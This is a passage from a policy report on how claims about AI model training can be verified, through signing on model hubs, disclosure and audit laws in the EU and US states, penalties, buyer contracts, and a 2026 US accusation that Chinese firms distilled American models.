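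HTTP Public Key Pinning, an earlier scheme that relied on website owners, let a site tell browsers to accept only certain keys in future. Few sites used it, and those that did often made mistakes. A site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome eventually removed the feature. Software that remembers a model's expected signer carries a similar risk, because publishers sometimes change their email addresses and login providers for innocent reasons.

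Models have no equivalent of Chrome, because people download them with many different programs and companies often keep internal copies. Hugging Face is probably the closest thing to a gatekeeper, since it controls both uploads to its site and its own download software. It could sign models at upload, as Kaggle's prototype does, and have its download program check the signature and stop if the check fails. It could also refuse uploads without a valid signature.

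A hub can phase in this requirement. npm introduced its extra approval step as an option, then made it the default for trusted-publishing setups created after September 3 and left older ones unchanged. Hugging Face could start by requiring signatures on new versions of models with more than 100 downloads. By Erfan and colleagues' count, this would affect only 3.3% of its models. Some publishers would complain or leave, though Schorlemmer and colleagues see no sign that requiring signatures has made Maven Central less popular.

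## What laws and buyers require as proof

Governments could require evidence about training if hubs don't, but none of the main laws requires a publisher to prove a training claim, and most of them wouldn't apply to Tern-7B. Several laws do require publishers to disclose information about their models, and Illinois will require the largest publishers to hire an auditor from 2028.

### Disclosing, being audited and proving

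The publisher of Tern-7B claims to have trained it on dataset D. Under a duty to disclose, the publisher would have to describe D, and users would take its word for the description. Under a duty to be audited, an outside auditor would examine the publisher's records and give an opinion, so users would depend on the auditor's competence and on what the publisher let the auditor see. Under a duty to prove, the publisher would have to supply evidence that fails a check if the claim is false, such as a record of training steps that others can repeat.

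| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires about training | Who checks | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above roughly 10²³ operations | A public summary of training content, and technical documentation on request | The EU's AI Office | Exempt from the documentation, not the summary |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The same, plus notice of crossing the threshold | The AI Office | No exemption |
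| California AB 2013 | Anyone offering generative AI to Californians | A summary of the datasets, covering 12 topics | Nobody routinely, though the state can sue | No exemption |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing about the data | State officials, who can sue | No exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Nothing about the data | An independent auditor from 2028, and state officials | No exemption |

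Under these rules, a publisher may add a cryptographic digest, signature or commitment to its disclosures, but it isn't required to and gets no legal credit for doing so. EU law does require some provenance signals, such as watermarks or metadata, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes these as marking content that an AI system has generated or altered. They don't show how the publisher made the system.

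### The EU's summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary has entries for large public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, and any models that generated synthetic training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including how much computation the training took.

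These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force a few days earlier, delayed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley notes that the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers stayed on schedule. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate a model and request changes, according to AI Tech Connect.

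The AI Office probably won't check a summary line by line. The Act's preamble says the Office should monitor whether providers have met these duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. An official might notice that a provider left a section blank, but is much less likely to notice that benchmark B is missing from a list of datasets.

Whether a model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations also depends on the publisher's own count. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the provider has to evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require cryptographic proof of the count, although researchers are working on such proofs. Tern-7B's training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. That total is also slightly below the 10²³ operations that the Commission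 uses as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose, so Tern-7B's publisher might not have to write a summary.

The open-source exemption waives the technical documentation requirement for models that have a free licence and public weights and are below the systemic-risk threshold. This is odd where training claims are concerned, because public weights don't reveal what data went into them and, as Islam and Zaman found, publishers of open-weight models usually disclose little about it. The exemption saves small publishers some work but removes a document that could have helped an investigator.

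### California's dataset summaries

AB 2013 would probably cover Tern-7B because the law has no size threshold and applies to free models as well as paid ones. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires the developer to post a "high-level summary" that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Someone who materially changes what a model does by fine-tuning it also counts as a developer.

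Even an accurate summary wouldn't settle the question about benchmark B, because the statute defines training to include testing and validating a model. An honest publisher that only tested Tern-7B on B might list B alongside D, just as a publisher that trained the model on B would.

Nobody routinely checks the training data summaries that California's AB 2013 requires. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Enforcement is left to the attorney general's discretion under California's general law against unfair competition, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

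### The frontier laws and the Illinois audit

The other three state laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,200 times what Tern-7B used. Even Llama-3.1-405B, at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵, falls below it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not exempt developers of open-weight models above the threshold, because it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. New York amended the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

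A covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and they must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither document has to describe the training data.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted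 versions of published documents, though the developer can make it read them on site and forbid copying.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a risk assessment it promised to do, but has no duty to establish which data the company trained on. The framework must cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, so the audit might also reveal weak defences against intruders. That requirement doesn't extend to signing the weights when the company releases them.

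Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make companies easier to compare, but it does not prevent them from reporting false figures. The audit rules require only the lead auditor's signature, on the report.

An early version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The final law does not require them.

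### What penalties for false statements add

All three frontier laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could include claims about training. For example, if a large developer falsely announced that it had removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data, the statement would plausibly concern its management of catastrophic risk. A false claim about benchmark B usually wouldn't, although general laws against deceptive marketing might apply.

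A penalty gives the publisher a reason to be careful, but someone still has to discover the lie. California's maximum is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois allow the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. If the company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100,000, which is probably less than the commercial value of making its model look much better. Damage to its reputation could cost much more. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, including for misleading answers to the AI Office.

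The state laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's legislature added this exception while cutting the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exception seems fair to a publisher whose data an intruder has poisoned, but it means investigators may have to establish what the publisher knew.

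Signed records would make these penalties more useful, because a publisher couldn't easily disown its claims or substitute a cleaner dataset during an investigation. The penalties would also give publishers a reason not to sign false claims.

### Buyers and government guidance

Government security advice goes further than the disclosure laws, but it is not binding. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommended that organisations track where their AI training data came from, check the data with cryptographic hashes, and sign trusted versions with quantum-resistant signatures. Following this advice would cover most of the record-keeping that Tern-7B's publisher needs for claim 3.

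Government buyers could make the advice a condition of sale, but no major one appears to require a signed model. In December 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies when they buy large language models. A month later, it withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices. Agencies now decide what evidence they need, and they can still ask for a bill of materials.

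The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require bills of materials for most software products from December 2027. A product containing Tern-7B would need one, but it is unclear how much information about the model the bill would have to include. A list of components doesn't have to trace the weights to their training data.

A private buyer can demand more. A hospital buying a product built on Tern-7B could put the model's digest in the contract, require a signature from a named publisher, and reserve the right to have an auditor open the commitment to D. If the claims proved false, the hospital could sue for breach of contract. A company that downloads Tern-7B for free has much less leverage, because open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty.

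### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its use at this scale and in breach of the American companies' terms.

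DeepSeek had already given a different account of part of its training. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it said the base model's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained text generated by OpenAI's models but denied deliberately adding such text during the final stage of pretraining.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek is detailed about models and capabilities, but it contains no request logs or sample data that an outsider could check. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or given the wrong period. Neither error would show that the central accusation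 is false, but an outsider can't tell from the advisory what explains the discrepancy.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Even perfect records of computing time wouldn't settle this, since the disagreement is over what the figure should include.

What could an accused company show to support a denial? It would need to have kept three things from the start:

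- A dated commitment to all the training data, including the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- Evidence tying that data to the training run, such as checkpoints and batches that an auditor can replay.
- The origin of each document. For web text, this could be a public crawl and the filtering code. For synthetic text, it could be the digest of the model that wrote it, with the prompt and random seed, so that the auditor could generate a sample again.

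Replay checks would work much better here than for benchmark B because the alleged additions are so large. If a publisher secretly added five billion tokens to a run with batches of four million tokens, the additions would fill 1,250 batches. An auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would almost certainly find at least one of those batches.

The publisher could avoid this by including the distilled text in its declared data and labelling it as something else, so the records of origin matter most. The American companies could help by giving a neutral auditor hashes of the answers they sent to suspicious accounts, which the auditor could compare with the training data. A match would support the accusation, but paraphrased answers wouldn't match. Tests that compare the models' weights wouldn't detect distillation.

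No current rule requires a company to produce such a file. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether it used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. The EU's template has a field for the model's name, but relies on the provider to fill it in honestly. The frontier laws don't cover the subject. The agencies' recommendations focus on stopping the extraction. They advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can route suspected operators to weaker models without notifying them.

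An innocent company would also have little incentive to open its data to an auditor. It would expose valuable secrets to answer an accusation it could legally ignore, and its critics might not trust the auditor anyway.

### Should governments require more?

Supporters of mandates argue that voluntary disclosure is too uneven. New York's legislature found that some developers don't provide consistent or sufficient information, and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. A common format would let buyers compare publishers. Mandates can also raise uptake quickly, as the near-universal signing on Maven Central suggests.

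A federal judge accepted part of this argument in March 2026, when xAI tried to block AB 2013. The judge reasoned that information about datasets helps the public choose between models (quoted in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The ruling only denied xAI a temporary block. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and hadn't published a decision by November 28.

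xAI's main practical objection is that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the lawsuit. The judge agreed that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's case too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which suggests that a company can comply without giving much away. It may also suggest that the summaries aren't very informative.

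The work of complying is a more serious problem for small publishers. The frontier laws apply most duties only to publishers with more than $500 million in revenue, but AB 2013 could require a hobbyist who releases a fine-tuned model to document its data. Twelve short answers are manageable for someone who collected the data, but harder for someone who started from a model whose publisher disclosed almost nothing.

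Companies may also comply only on paper. The auditor judges an Illinois developer against a framework the developer wrote, so vague promises are easier to keep than specific ones. Nobody has to verify training claims, so for those claims it is too generous to say that the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", as one supporter quoted by Illinois Senate Democrats did.

The trade-secret objection is much weaker against a requirement to *commit* to the training data than against a requirement to publish it. A large model publisher could sign its released files and, before training, give a regulator a Merkle root of the data, which is a single hash that fixes the data's contents. Both steps take little work, and the root needn't reveal anything about the documents. The regulator would need the power to inspect a random sample of the data and replay some training steps, or the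 filing would go unchecked.

Mandating complete proofs of training would be premature, because nobody can yet produce one for a model of Tern-7B's size at a reasonable cost. Publishers would either stop releasing models where the rule applied or spend their effort looking for exemptions.
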